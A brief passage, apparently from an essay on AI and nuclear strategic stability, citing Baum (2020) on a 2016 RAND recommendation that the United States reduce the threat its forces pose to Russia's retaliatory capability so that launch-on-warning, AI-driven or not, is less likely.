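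A country can also influence its rival's posture. According to Baum (2020), the 2016 RAND paper recommends, among other things, that the United States consider visible but reasonable changes to its forces so that they pose less of a threat to Russia's ability to retaliate. Russia would then have less reason to launch on a warning, whether or not it came from AI.
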